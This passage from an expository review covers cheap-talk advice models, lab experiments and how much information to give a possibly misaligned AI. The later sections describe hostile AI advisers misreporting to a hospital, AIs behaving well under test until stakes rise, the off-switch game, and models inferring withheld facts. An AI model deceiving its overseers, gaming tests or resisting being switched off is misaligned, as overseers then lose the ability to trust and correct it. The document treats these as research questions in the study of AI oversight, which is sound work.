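Even if analysts are bound to know what policymakers want, an intelligence service can weaken their reasons to act on it. Butler's idea of appointing a chairman in his last post does this, much as a fixed wage removes the worker's reason to flatter in Prendergast's model. Kent's separate organisation does it for ordinary analysts by keeping policy officials from controlling their careers. Senior intelligence officers are the least protected because, as Pillar points out, they deal with policymakers face to face and can lose their posts.

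The 2002 estimate also departs from the simple model because Congress requested it, before voting on whether to authorise the war, from agencies that reported to the president. The analysts' reasons to shade their advice came from the executive, but Congress had to act on it, so hiding Congress's wishes from the analysts would have achieved nothing. Pillar considers making intelligence services answer to the legislature as fully as to the executive, so that the two pressures partly offset each other. He warns that a service that answers to both may antagonise one whenever it responds to the other.

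## Do real advisers behave as the theory assumes?

An expert with coarse knowledge can't pass on detail, so limiting what an expert knows helps the decision-maker only if distorted advice would otherwise do more harm than the loss of detail. Outsiders can rarely measure the distortion. Investigators asked intelligence analysts whether they had shaded their judgements on Iraq, but could not see what the analysts privately believed. In a laboratory, experimenters know what the expert saw and can compare it with what the expert said.

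### People reveal more than the theory allows

According to a survey of such experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) were the first to test Crawford and Sobel's model. Four experts advised four decision-makers in changing pairs over twelve rounds, with four possible states and payoffs that gave the experts a bias. As the theory predicts, a smaller bias led to more informative advice and higher earnings for the decision-makers. But at the larger biases, no equilibrium explained how people behaved.

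In the experiment reported in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) let the state be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The expert could name any set of these states, and the decision-maker saw one number that a computer drew at random from the set. They focused on a bias so large that babbling is the only equilibrium. The experts' messages still carried information about the state, and the decision-makers relied on them more than they should have. Researchers call this over-communication.

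Wang, Spezio and Camerer also found over-communication in 2010, using the states 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. In equilibrium, an expert with a bias of 1 can reveal at most whether the state is 1, and an expert with a bias of 2 can reveal nothing. *Cheap Talk Games* repeated the experiment in Taiwan. Over-communication appeared again, but people came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three states.

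Over-communication doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. In Cai and Wang's experiment, average payoffs for both sides were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Their explanation is that the most truthful experts often weren't matched with the most trusting decision-makers. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers who knew an asset's quality could make unverifiable claims about it. Buyers often believed inflated claims and paid more than the asset was worth.

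Contrary to the theory, people also don't divide the scale into intervals. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, experts in these studies tend to report the true state plus some amount. A decision-maker who knew the amount could subtract it and learn the state, so the habit should not last among people who understand the game.

Over-communication lasts in some experiments but not in others. In a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, it was still strong after forty rounds. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two experts with hidden biases advised one decision-maker. Exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down, although the decision-makers did well by averaging the two reports.

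### Dislike of lying, or limited reasoning?

Some people may tell the truth because they dislike lying. Others may tell it, or exaggerate only a little, because they haven't fully thought through how the decision-maker will respond. The first group will probably stay honest when they understand the game better, but the second may not.

The formal version of the second explanation is called level-k reasoning. Suppose the state is 0.42 and the manager's bias is 0.1. A level-0 manager reports 0.42. A level-1 manager expects the shareholders to believe the report, so reports 0.52. A level-2 manager expects them to subtract 0.1, so reports 0.62. Shareholders also differ in how many steps of reasoning they take, so they subtract different amounts.

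Cai and Wang assigned three-quarters of their participants to one such type, counting a person as a match if the type predicted more than 60 per cent of their choices. Few participants were at level 0, and most of the classified experts were at level 1 or 2. With the large bias, a level-2 expert says "9" whatever the state, and "9" was by far the most common message.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer also tracked their experts' eyes. The experts looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, as people would if they started from the truth and worked upwards. Their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or just of mental effort.

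People also seem to care about literal truth. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, find that participants who can be vague choose messages consistent with the truth but exploit the messages' imprecision. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment by Wood in which adding messages such as "the state is 1, 2 or 3" improved communication. Wood estimated that honesty and limited reasoning both contributed, and that limited reasoning mattered more.

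*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compares the two explanations directly. The expert sees a colour, blue or green with equal probability, and the decision-maker then picks one of three actions.

| Colour | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Expert 80, decision-maker 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Green | Expert 30, decision-maker 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

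If the decision-maker believed every report, an expert who saw green would get 10 for reporting green and 30 for reporting blue. The decision-maker therefore ignores the report in equilibrium, picks Z, and gets 50 instead of the 80 they would get if the expert were always honest.

Participants played in teams of two. Each suggested a move to their partner and gave reasons, which showed the researchers what they expected the other side to do. In a separate task, they reported private information to the experimenter, with no other player to outwit.

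Most experts, including the great majority of those who told the truth, made the best choice given what they expected. For instance, an expert who sees blue and expects to be believed earns the most by saying "blue". Honesty in the separate task did little to predict honesty in the game. Telling participants which rounds counted towards the other side's pay didn't change how they communicated, so concern for the other side had little effect.

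This evidence suggests that limited reasoning is the main cause of over-communication, at least among people playing an unfamiliar game for small sums. A decision-maker should therefore be cautious about relying on the honesty of an expert who has had years to learn how she responds.

### Noise and mediators in the laboratory

In theory, a noisy channel can help only because a fully informed expert would otherwise convey too little, so over-communication removes much of its advantage. The 2001 experiment included a game with the same pattern of incentives as the headman and his carrier pigeon, but with a perfectly reliable channel. In equilibrium the decision-maker should ignore the expert, yet in the last five of the forty rounds, experts in the position of a headman with a failed harvest always got the action they wanted. Blume, Lai and Lim conclude that this leaves little room for noise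 to help, and in 2017 they knew of no experiment that had tried it.

In a related survey technique called randomised response, the person answering adds the noise. Suppose an employer asks staff whether they have ever stolen from the firm. Each employee privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a six, and otherwise answers truthfully. If one employee in ten has stolen and everyone follows the instructions, a quarter of all answers will be "yes", and only 40 per cent of those will come from thieves. But nobody else sees the die, so a thief can still lie and say "no". Blume, Lai and Lim, who tested the technique in the laboratory in 2015, point out that it depends on people having at least a slight preference for telling the truth or following instructions.

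*Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023) tests a mediator in a game where direct advice can convey nothing in equilibrium but advice through a mediator can. Experts talking directly drifted towards sending the same message in every state, while those using the mediator drifted towards sending different messages in different states. A 2019 draft of the paper describes the resulting gain in payoffs as moderate. Experts revealed more than the theory predicts in the early rounds of direct talk, which at first narrowed the gap between direct and mediated talk, and they consistently revealed less than it predicts through the mediator. The published version adds that mediation helps only under certain conditions.

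### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether a decision-maker does better with an expert who knows less, and no later one appears to. Wood's comes closest, with a version in which the expert saw either the exact state or only a range of three states. These experts' choices were indistinguishable from those of fully informed experts with the same messages available. But the bias was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so any two actions resulting from advice would have to be at least 4 apart. In theory, advice can't work at that bias however much the expert knows, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit.

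The game that Wang, Spezio and Camerer used could, at a bias of 1, provide a proper test of whether a less-informed expert makes the decision-maker better off. Half the experts would learn the exact state, and the others only whether it was 1, between 2 and 4, or 5. If losses were squared and any action could be chosen, the decision-maker's expected loss in equilibrium would be 1 with the fully informed experts and 0.4 with the others.

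Such an experiment might support the theory better than the existing ones, because limited reasoning matters less when knowledge is coarse. Suppose the manager knows only which quarter of the scale contains the state, and has a bias of 0.1. A level-1 manager expects to be believed, and therefore does best by telling the truth. A level-2 manager expects shareholders to have worked this out and to believe the report, and so also tells the truth. Further steps of reasoning don't change the report. If the manager knew the state exactly, each step would add another 0.1 to the report.

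### Learning agents and language models

Researchers have run the same test on artificial advisers. Condorelli and Furlan simulated agents that learned the game by trial and error and, according to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, found that advice tended to become less informative as the bias grew. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the state, a bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The models mostly announced the state plus their bias, as a level-1 reasoner would. On a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for full revelation, their messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Prompts that told the models to maximise their own payoff produced almost the same results as prompts that stressed honesty.

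This doesn't prove that the models are honest. The listener was a statistical program that had learned to undo the exaggeration, and with such a listener an expert does better by revealing everything than by using the equilibrium intervals. The paper acknowledges that it can't show what the models would do if they did better by being vague. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four models built for step-by-step reasoning could often name a correct interval, and the best did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages. The other four never did.

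### How many honest experts make the limit a mistake?

The running example shows roughly what share of managers must be honest before the shareholders should let the manager see everything. Suppose a share q of managers always report exactly what they know, and the rest want an investment 0.1 above the state and report whatever serves them best. The shareholders know q but can't tell which kind of manager they have. With the five-band survey, both kinds report the band, so the loss is 0.0033 whatever q is.

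If managers know the exact state, the self-interested ones will name figures that an honest manager might have named. Suppose q, the share of managers who are honest, is 3/4. In equilibrium, a self-interested manager adds 0.133 to the state, and the shareholders invest 0.033 less than the figure they hear. When they hear 0.6, the state is 0.6 three times in four and 0.467 otherwise, so they invest the average, 0.567. A self-interested manager in state 0.467 wants exactly that investment, so the manager has no reason to add more or less.

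The shareholders' action is off by 0.033 with an honest manager and by 0.1 with a self-interested one:

¾ × 0.033² + ¼ × 0.1² = 0.0033

This is the same as the loss with five bands. In general, a self-interested manager adds b/q, and the shareholders' loss is b²(1 − q)/q. Equal bands of width 2b give a loss of b²/3, so the two losses are equal when q is 3/4, whatever the bias.

This ignores the ends of the scale, but the table accounts for them. Near the top, self-interested managers run out of higher figures to claim, which helps the shareholders slightly and lowers the break-even point to about 72 per cent when b is 0.1.

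| Share of honest managers | Loss if managers know the exact state | Loss with five bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 50 per cent | 0.0081 | 0.0033 |
| 72 per cent | 0.0034 | 0.0033 |
| 90 per cent | 0.0010 | 0.0033 |
| All | 0 | 0.0033 |

The calculation assumes that honest managers report the plain figure even though the shareholders will discount it, that the other managers reason perfectly, and that the shareholders know both the bias and q. If the shareholders could recognise the honest managers, perhaps from past forecasts, they could show those managers everything and keep the five bands for the rest.

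Shareholders can do better without the limit when managers are less sophisticated, even if every manager exaggerates. Suppose half of managers add 0.1 to the state and half add 0.2. Shareholders who subtract 0.15 are then off by 0.05 each time, except at the ends of the scale, and lose 0.0025. If all managers add exactly 0.1, as the language models nearly did, shareholders can recover the state, and the five bands only discard information.

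In all these cases, shareholders can subtract the average exaggeration, so their loss depends on how much exaggeration varies between managers. With a bias of 0.1, the five-band survey is better for them if the standard deviation of the amount added is more than about 0.058. An equal mix of managers who add nothing, 0.1 and 0.2 is above that threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.082 and a loss of 0.0067. The experts whom Cai and Wang could classify were mostly at levels 1 and 2, which is closer to the half-and-half mix, where the shareholders do better without the limit. But a quarter of the participants fitted no type, and decision-makers who don't know the average exaggeration have to guess how much to subtract.

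## How much should a possibly misaligned AI be told?

The shareholders in the running example know that their manager wants an investment 0.1 above the state. Few people could describe a new AI system's aims so precisely. It may share its users' aims or be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from theirs, and testing may not show which. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much information to give such a system.

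### A hospital whose adviser may be hostile

A hospital has to decide which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows from its records what share of patients need the treatment. It can also let the AI see another attribute of each patient, such as whether their irregular heartbeats follow a certain pattern. The AI knows how that attribute relates to need, but the hospital doesn't. The AI reports what share of patients need treatment among those with the attribute and among those without it, and the hospital treats any group whose reported share is at least half.

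A helpful AI reports the true shares. A hostile one tries to make the hospital do as badly as possible, and will report any shares that the records don't contradict. The reported shares must therefore average to the overall share the hospital already knows.

Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need treatment and 40 per cent have the attribute. In the best case, these are the same patients and the AI reports this, so the hospital treats them all and gains 0.4 per patient on average. A hostile AI that knew the same fact could report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with the records. The hospital then treats only the 60 per cent who don't need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

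Now suppose that only 25 per cent of patients need treatment and that the attribute picks out 1 per cent of patients. To get the other 99 per cent treated, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which would be 49.5 per cent of all patients. The hospital knows from its records that only 25 per cent do, so the AI can cause it to mistreat at most 1 per cent of its patients, a loss of 0.01. A helpful AI can gain at most 0.01.

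### Trust, distrust and hedging

The table shows some of the hospital's options when 40 per cent of patients need treatment.

| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that 19 per cent of patients have | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| An attribute that 21 per cent have | 0.21 | −0.41 |
| An attribute that 40 per cent have | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Fudenberg and Liang call the top row the distrust point, the bottom row the trust point, and a point just below 20 per cent the hedge point. Up to the hedge point, a hostile AI can get only the patients with the attribute treated, because claiming that half of the others need treatment would contradict the records. Beyond it, the AI can get the others treated instead, and the worst case suddenly becomes much worse. Moving from the hedge point to the trust point improves the best case by 0.2 but worsens the worst case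 by 0.4.

Hedge points exist only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, the records are informative enough to rule out the larger lie, and each 0.01 added to the best case lowers the worst case by exactly 0.01.

A hospital can weight the two cases by how likely it thinks the AI is to be hostile. With 40 per cent of patients in need, it should choose the trust point if that chance is below a third, the hedge point if it is between a third and a half, and the distrust point if it is higher. With 25 per cent in need, the hedge point is never the best choice, and the hospital should switch from trust to distrust at a half. An attribute that only 1 per cent of patients have makes sense for a hospital that limits the harm it will accept, however likely the AI is to be hostile.

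### Singling out rare groups in great need

The hospital can do better if it can also limit how much the attribute reveals. Fudenberg and Liang show that when at most a third of patients need treatment, a moderately worried hospital should choose an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't.

Suppose that 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the hospital gives the best and worst cases equal weight. The best attribute picks out about 13 per cent of patients. In the best case, all of them need treatment. The hospital pools everyone else, and each of those patients has about a 13 per cent chance of needing treatment. The best case is a gain of 0.134 and the worst a loss of 0.098, for an average gain of 0.018. With an unrestricted attribute, the two cases would cancel out.

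The restriction helps because it limits a hostile AI more than a helpful one. A helpful AI has little use for knowing exactly who would be harmed by the treatment, since the hospital wouldn't treat most patients anyway. A hostile AI could use that knowledge to choose whom to harm. Without that knowledge, even the worst choice of patients includes some who need treatment. With the restriction, the hospital should keep using the AI until the weight the hospital puts on the worst case reaches two-thirds, instead of half.

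### How this differs from advice with a known bias

The five-band survey gives the manager a reason to be honest, but no spacing of the bands would give a wholly hostile AI such a reason. The hospital's restriction limits the damage the AI's lies can do without changing its reasons to lie.

The hospital's restriction also has a drawback that the shareholders' does not. The shareholders gain from the manager's ignorance, but a helpful AI would have told the hospital everything, so if the AI is helpful, the hospital loses the benefit of any information it withheld. In return, the hospital doesn't need to know the size or direction of any bias.

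In low-need groups, the hospital could get the same protection by showing the AI every attribute and refusing to treat more than 1 per cent of patients on its advice. The best and worst cases would again be 0.01 and −0.01. So in the simple version of the model, with unrestricted attributes, limiting the AI's information protects the hospital only by limiting the number of treatments.

### A quota and a floor

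The later version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, June 2026), treats these two limits separately. In it, the AI no longer reports anything. The hospital fixes the share of each group that will be treated, which it can easily check, and the AI chooses the patients.

With 40 per cent of patients in need and a quota of 40 per cent, a hostile AI can no longer get all of the other 60 per cent treated, so the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. There are no longer any hedge points. If there is no limit on what the AI's inputs may reveal, any gain in the best case again lowers the worst case by the same amount, and a hospital that puts more than half the weight on the worst case should not use the AI.

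Restricting the AI's inputs can make it worth using. In an example from the paper, four-ninths of patients need treatment and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted inputs, the hospital can do no better than shut the AI out. The best design uses inputs that never put a patient's chance of needing treatment below a third, and has the AI select exactly one patient in six for treatment. A helpful AI selects only patients who need treatment, for a gain of 1/6. The most harm a hostile AI can do is select patients of whom only a third need it, for a loss of 1/18. The weighted average is a gain of 1/36.

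Fudenberg and Liang apply the same design to three age groups. As the hospital puts more weight on the worst case, it should stop using the AI first for patients over 75, of whom 10 per cent need treatment, when the weight reaches about 0.56. It should do the same at about 0.71 for patients aged 40 to 75, of whom 70 per cent need treatment, and at about 0.90 for those aged 18 to 39, of whom four-ninths do. The limits differ because the floor under a patient's chance of need can't be higher than the group's average. In the oldest group, the hospital loses at least 0.8 on average for each patient a hostile AI picks. In the youngest, the loss can be as low as 0.11. In the middle group, where the hospital would otherwise treat everyone, the AI in effect picks whom to leave out, and the hospital loses at least 0.4 for each bad pick. Just below each limit, though, the hospital lets the AI decide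 about hardly anyone.

### What the hospital has to know

The quota is a solid protection because the hospital can count treatments. The floor is much less solid because it depends on the assumption that no value of an input could push a patient's chance of needing treatment below a third. The hospital is assumed to know nothing else about how the input relates to need. If the floor is wrong and a hostile AI can pick patients none of whom need treatment, the worst case in the example becomes −1/6 and the weighted average falls to a loss of 1/24. The AI must also be unable to infer the forbidden inputs from the permitted ones.

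The best and worst cases can also arise under different facts about the patients. In the hospital example, 25 per cent of patients need treatment and 25 per cent have the attribute. If these are the same patients, a helpful AI adds 0.25, while a hostile one can at worst persuade the hospital not to treat them, which leaves the hospital no better or worse off. If the attribute is unrelated to need, a helpful AI adds nothing, while a hostile one can cause a loss of 0.125 by claiming that everyone with the attribute needs treatment.

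How much the hospital should trust the AI therefore depends on how likely the attribute is to be useful. If there is an even chance that it is useful, the hospital should listen unless it thinks the probability that the AI is hostile is above two-thirds. If the chance is only one in five, that limit drops to one-third. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital has no such odds because it doesn't know how the attribute relates to need, so it weighs the extremes instead. The 2025 version also considers a hospital that weighs the most and least favourable facts separately from the AI's aims.

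The model also has only one round of decisions. A real hospital could see how its patients fared and drop an AI whose choices turned out badly, so a hostile AI might behave well until the stakes were high. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) addresses this by withholding a different fact from the AI, whether a task is real or a test. As Fudenberg and Liang summarise the result, a decision-maker who can run enough tests on an AI with imperfect recall does as well as if she knew its aims. Misaligned systems either misbehave in a test or behave well to avoid being caught. The AI's poor memory matters because an AI that could count its earlier tasks might work out when the tests were over.

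Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the AI is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, and leave partial alignment for later work. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study the cases in between. They ask when a person should hand decisions to an AI while unsure about its values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the options open to it. Trusting the AI with any decision that might arise requires nearly perfect alignment, but trusting it with a particular kind of decision can make sense even when its values differ somewhat from the person's, if it knows enough more than the person or has enough additional options.

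The manager example shows why the two cases differ. Shareholders lose only 0.01 by letting the manager choose any investment. But if the choice were between the best investment for shareholders and one 0.1 higher, the manager would always choose the higher one. A wide enough range of decisions will include some in which even a small difference in values changes the choice. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides reason perfectly about probabilities and payoffs, and acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice.

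### An AI that shares its user's aims

There may be reason to withhold information even from an AI that wants what its user wants. Such an AI may still be reluctant to let the user overrule it, and changing what either of them knows can affect that reluctance in unexpected ways.

Researchers study this question with the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it should act. Both want the same outcome, but the AI is unsure what the human prefers. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

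In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

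If the AI always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code. The human then approves it on version 2.0, where it gains 2 on average, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it would lose 1 on average, so the expected payoff is 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that any code the AI asks about is modern, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, but the human no longer has any say over legacy code.

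If the human knew everything the AI knew, the AI could always wait without any loss. It might seem to follow that giving the human more information, or the AI less, would make the AI wait more often. Garber and colleagues show that both steps can do the opposite. In a variant of the example, there are three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
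|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait for approval and for the human to approve only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which the human then approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI still always waited. The human's extra knowledge makes it more useful for them to know which type of code the AI has found, and the AI can reveal this only by waiting with one type and not the other.

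The AI wouldn't need to do this if it could tell the human the type of code. The human could then refuse exactly the harmful combinations, and the expected payoff would be 5/3. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it sees can always wait without loss. But if the AI has only a limited set of possible messages, adding one to the set can make it wait less often.

When a human and an AI have the same aims, giving either one more information never lowers the best payoff they can reach together. This extends Blackwell's result about a lone decision-maker to two parties. In this model, keeping information from the AI therefore can't improve the outcome and may not even make the AI easier to switch off. The result requires the human to understand what it means when the AI waits. If the human ignores that, giving the human more information can make both worse off.

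Garber and colleagues also assume that attending to the AI is no burden to the human, that the game lasts one round, and that the payoffs capture everything the human cares about. They point out that if the payoffs leave something out, an AI that maximises them by acting without asking could do harm. The assumption that the human and the AI share the same aims matters most here. The human in the file example can read the AI's question as a sign of modern code only because the AI has no reason to mislead. A misaligned AI would choose when to ask based on its own aims.

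### When the human is the biased party

Sometimes an organisation trusts its algorithm but not the people who use it. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies a decision-maker who designs a prediction algorithm, sees its prediction, and then either acts on it or leaves the decision to a human agent. The agent has private information but may have slightly different goals from hers. Xu's main example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of mistreatment. The system automatically sends the highest-scoring reports for investigation and leaves the rest to a social worker.

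Suppose investigating a case is worth 3 to the agency if the child is at risk and −2 if not, so it wants an investigation whenever the risk is above 40 per cent. The social worker, who has to do the work, investigates only if the risk is at least 70 per cent. If the algorithm puts the risk at 50 per cent, and the worker's own knowledge will move it to 20 or 80 per cent, the agency should leave the case to the worker. It would agree with the worker's decision either way, and its expected payoff is 1 instead of the 0.5 it would get by always investigating. Xu proves that leaving the decision to the agent is strictly better only in cases like this, where the decision-maker would make the same choice if she knew what the agent knows.

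A better-informed worker can leave the agency worse off. Suppose the algorithm puts the risk at 75 per cent. A worker who knows nothing more investigates, and the agency's expected payoff is 1.75. A worker who knows the family may conclude, with equal probability, that the risk is 90 per cent or 60 per cent. At 60 per cent the worker closes the case, although the agency would want an investigation, and the agency's expected payoff falls to 1.25. The agency could avoid this loss by ordering the investigation itself, unless a rule required a human to make every final decision. Xu concludes that such rules make some decisions worse.

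### Why the most accurate algorithm may not be best

The agency may also gain from a less precise algorithm. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 reported children are at risk. The most accurate algorithm available gives 250 children a score of 60 per cent and the other 750 a score of 20 per cent. The worker's own knowledge raises a warning for 70 per cent of children who are at risk and 20 per cent of those who aren't.

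With the accurate scores, a warning about a child in the higher group raises the worker's estimate of the risk to 84 per cent, so the worker investigates. A warning about a child in the lower group raises it only to 47 per cent, so the worker does not investigate, though the agency would like them to. The worker investigates 125 children, of whom 105 are at risk, and the agency's total payoff is 275.

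The agency could instead move 250 children, chosen at random, from the lower group into the higher one and give all 500 in that group a score of 40 per cent. A warning then raises the estimated risk to 70 per cent, just enough for the worker to investigate. The worker investigates 200 children, of whom 140 are at risk, and the total payoff rises to 300. With the vaguer score, the worker investigates children whose cases would otherwise stay closed. Xu finds that when the most accurate algorithm isn't the best one, the best one gives as much information as possible in one direction and less than it could in the other, as this one does.

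This gain is fragile. If the worker's threshold is really 72 per cent, warnings no longer lead to any investigations and the agency's payoff falls to zero, whereas with the accurate scores it would still be 275. Xu assumes that the agency knows exactly how the worker's preferences and information work, and suggests estimating them as a next step. The scheme also fails if the worker ever sees the finer scores.

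### Honest advice that stops people looking

An organisation can lose from better advice even if nobody is biased about the decision itself. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a person gets honest AI advice, decides how much further inquiry to do at her own expense, and then acts. The question is whether the advice improves her final decision, leaving aside the effort it saves her.

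The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 10 per cent chance of a severe condition, for which treatment is worth 3, and a 30 per cent chance of a mild one, for which it is worth 1. There is also a 60 per cent chance that treatment would do harm, making it worth −3. The more uncertainty a test removes, the more it costs the doctor.

Without the AI, the doctor does some testing before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average and the testing costs 0.244. Suppose an AI identifies severe cases perfectly but can't tell the other two types of patient apart. If it reports a severe case, the doctor treats the patient without testing. If it doesn't, treatment is twice as likely to harm the patient as to help, and the doctor no longer finds testing worthwhile and leaves the patient untreated. Her decisions are then worth 0.3 on average, 17.6 per cent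 less. She is still better off by 0.18 because she avoids the cost of testing. The loss falls on patients with the mild condition, because she no longer tests for it.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, because the AI can then make one state seem more or less likely but can't shift the doctor's attention from one distinction to another. They also show that whenever some advice does harm, the AI can be made gradually more informative in a way that first makes decisions worse and then better, since a perfect AI would leave the doctor nothing to look for. Making the AI's advice easier to interpret can also do harm, because the doctor is then more likely to look no further.

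The doctor in this model reasons perfectly. She stops testing because she pays for the tests herself and weighs that cost against the benefit to the patient. A hospital could remove the problem by paying for the tests or requiring them in doubtful cases. It could also hold back the AI's answer until the doctor had recorded her own findings, but she might test less if she expected to see the answer later.

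The size of the loss also depends on the assumed cost of testing. Under the example's cost formula, advice never leaves the doctor herself worse off when her effort is taken into account, but Chen and colleagues give another formula under which it can. They recommend that organisations check whether advice reduces follow-up tests and reviews, as well as whether final decisions are right.

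## Can anyone know what a capable AI will infer from what it is given?

The hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's example can count the treatments its AI selects, but it has to assume that the AI can't work out the facts the hospital withholds. Every other way of limiting an expert's knowledge relies on a similar assumption. Shareholders who order a rough survey can check the survey's contents, but not what the manager deduces from them. They may have a fair idea of what a human manager could deduce, but it is harder to judge what an AI trained on much of the internet could. Such an AI may also learn more without paying for research, unlike the experts in economic models of covert learning.

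### What it costs to be wrong

Suppose an AI with a bias of 0.1 takes over the manager's job, and the shareholders show it only which of five equal bands contains the state. If it knows nothing more, it reports the band honestly and the shareholders lose 0.0033.

Now suppose the AI has worked out the exact state, and the shareholders still believe its reports. Like the fully informed manager in the same position, it claims the next band up whenever the state is in the upper half of any band but the top one. The investment is up to 0.1 too high when the state is below 0.1, and up to 0.2 too high in each of the ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Above 0.7 it runs from 0.2 too high to 0.1 too low. Adding up the squared errors gives the shareholders' expected loss:

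[0.1³ + 3 × 0.2³ + (0.2³ + 0.1³)]/3 = 0.0113

The AI can cause all the damage knowing only which half of the band contains the state.

If the shareholders learn that the AI knows the exact state, they stop taking its reports literally. The interaction reverts to cheap talk, with two messages and a loss of 0.0308. The deception raised the loss by 0.0080, and discovering it raises the loss by another 0.0195.

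The shareholders' loss is higher once they discover the deception because, while deceived, they are unknowingly letting the AI choose from a menu of five investments. At a bias of 0.1, that is a reasonable form of delegation, with a loss of 0.0113, nearly as good as the 0.0100 from letting the AI invest freely. Once they know, they want to cut every investment the AI chooses, and they could keep the loss at 0.0113 only by binding themselves not to.

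Shareholders also lose if they wrongly suspect the AI of knowing more than the band. If they respond as they would to a fully informed expert, they invest either 0.15 or 0.65 and lose at least 0.0258.

| What the AI knows | What the shareholders think it knows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The band | The band | 0.0033 |
| The band and which half of it | The band | 0.0113 |
| The exact state | The band | 0.0113 |
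| The band and which half of it | The band and which half of it | 0.0203 |
| The exact state | The exact state | 0.0308 |
| The band | The exact state | At least 0.0258 |

Deception is the less harmful problem here only because the bias is small. An AI with a bias of 0.8 or more would always name the top band. Shareholders who believed it would lose 0.2433, almost three times what they would lose with no advice.

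### Piecing together a fact that no document states

Developers can try to keep a dangerous fact from an AI by deleting every training document that states it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer such a fact from hints scattered across the remaining documents.

Researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on about 25,000 short exchanges. Each exchange gave the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with code names such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

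The researchers then asked the model which city each code name stood for, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason step by step. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for picking one of the five at random. The model could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked what people commonly eat in the hidden city, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent, even though the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries.

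In another task, the models were trained only on the results of single coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' answers were inaccurate, but the researchers could use them to identify which of the two coins a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4.

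When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, it essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. An overseer who shows a model documents and asks what follows from them may therefore underestimate what the model would learn from being trained on them.

The researchers found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated facts, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it where it mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related skill, using facts from earlier training to explain later examples. It also cites evidence that models can work out and describe the behaviour their trainers are trying to produce.

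### Learning about people from ordinary text

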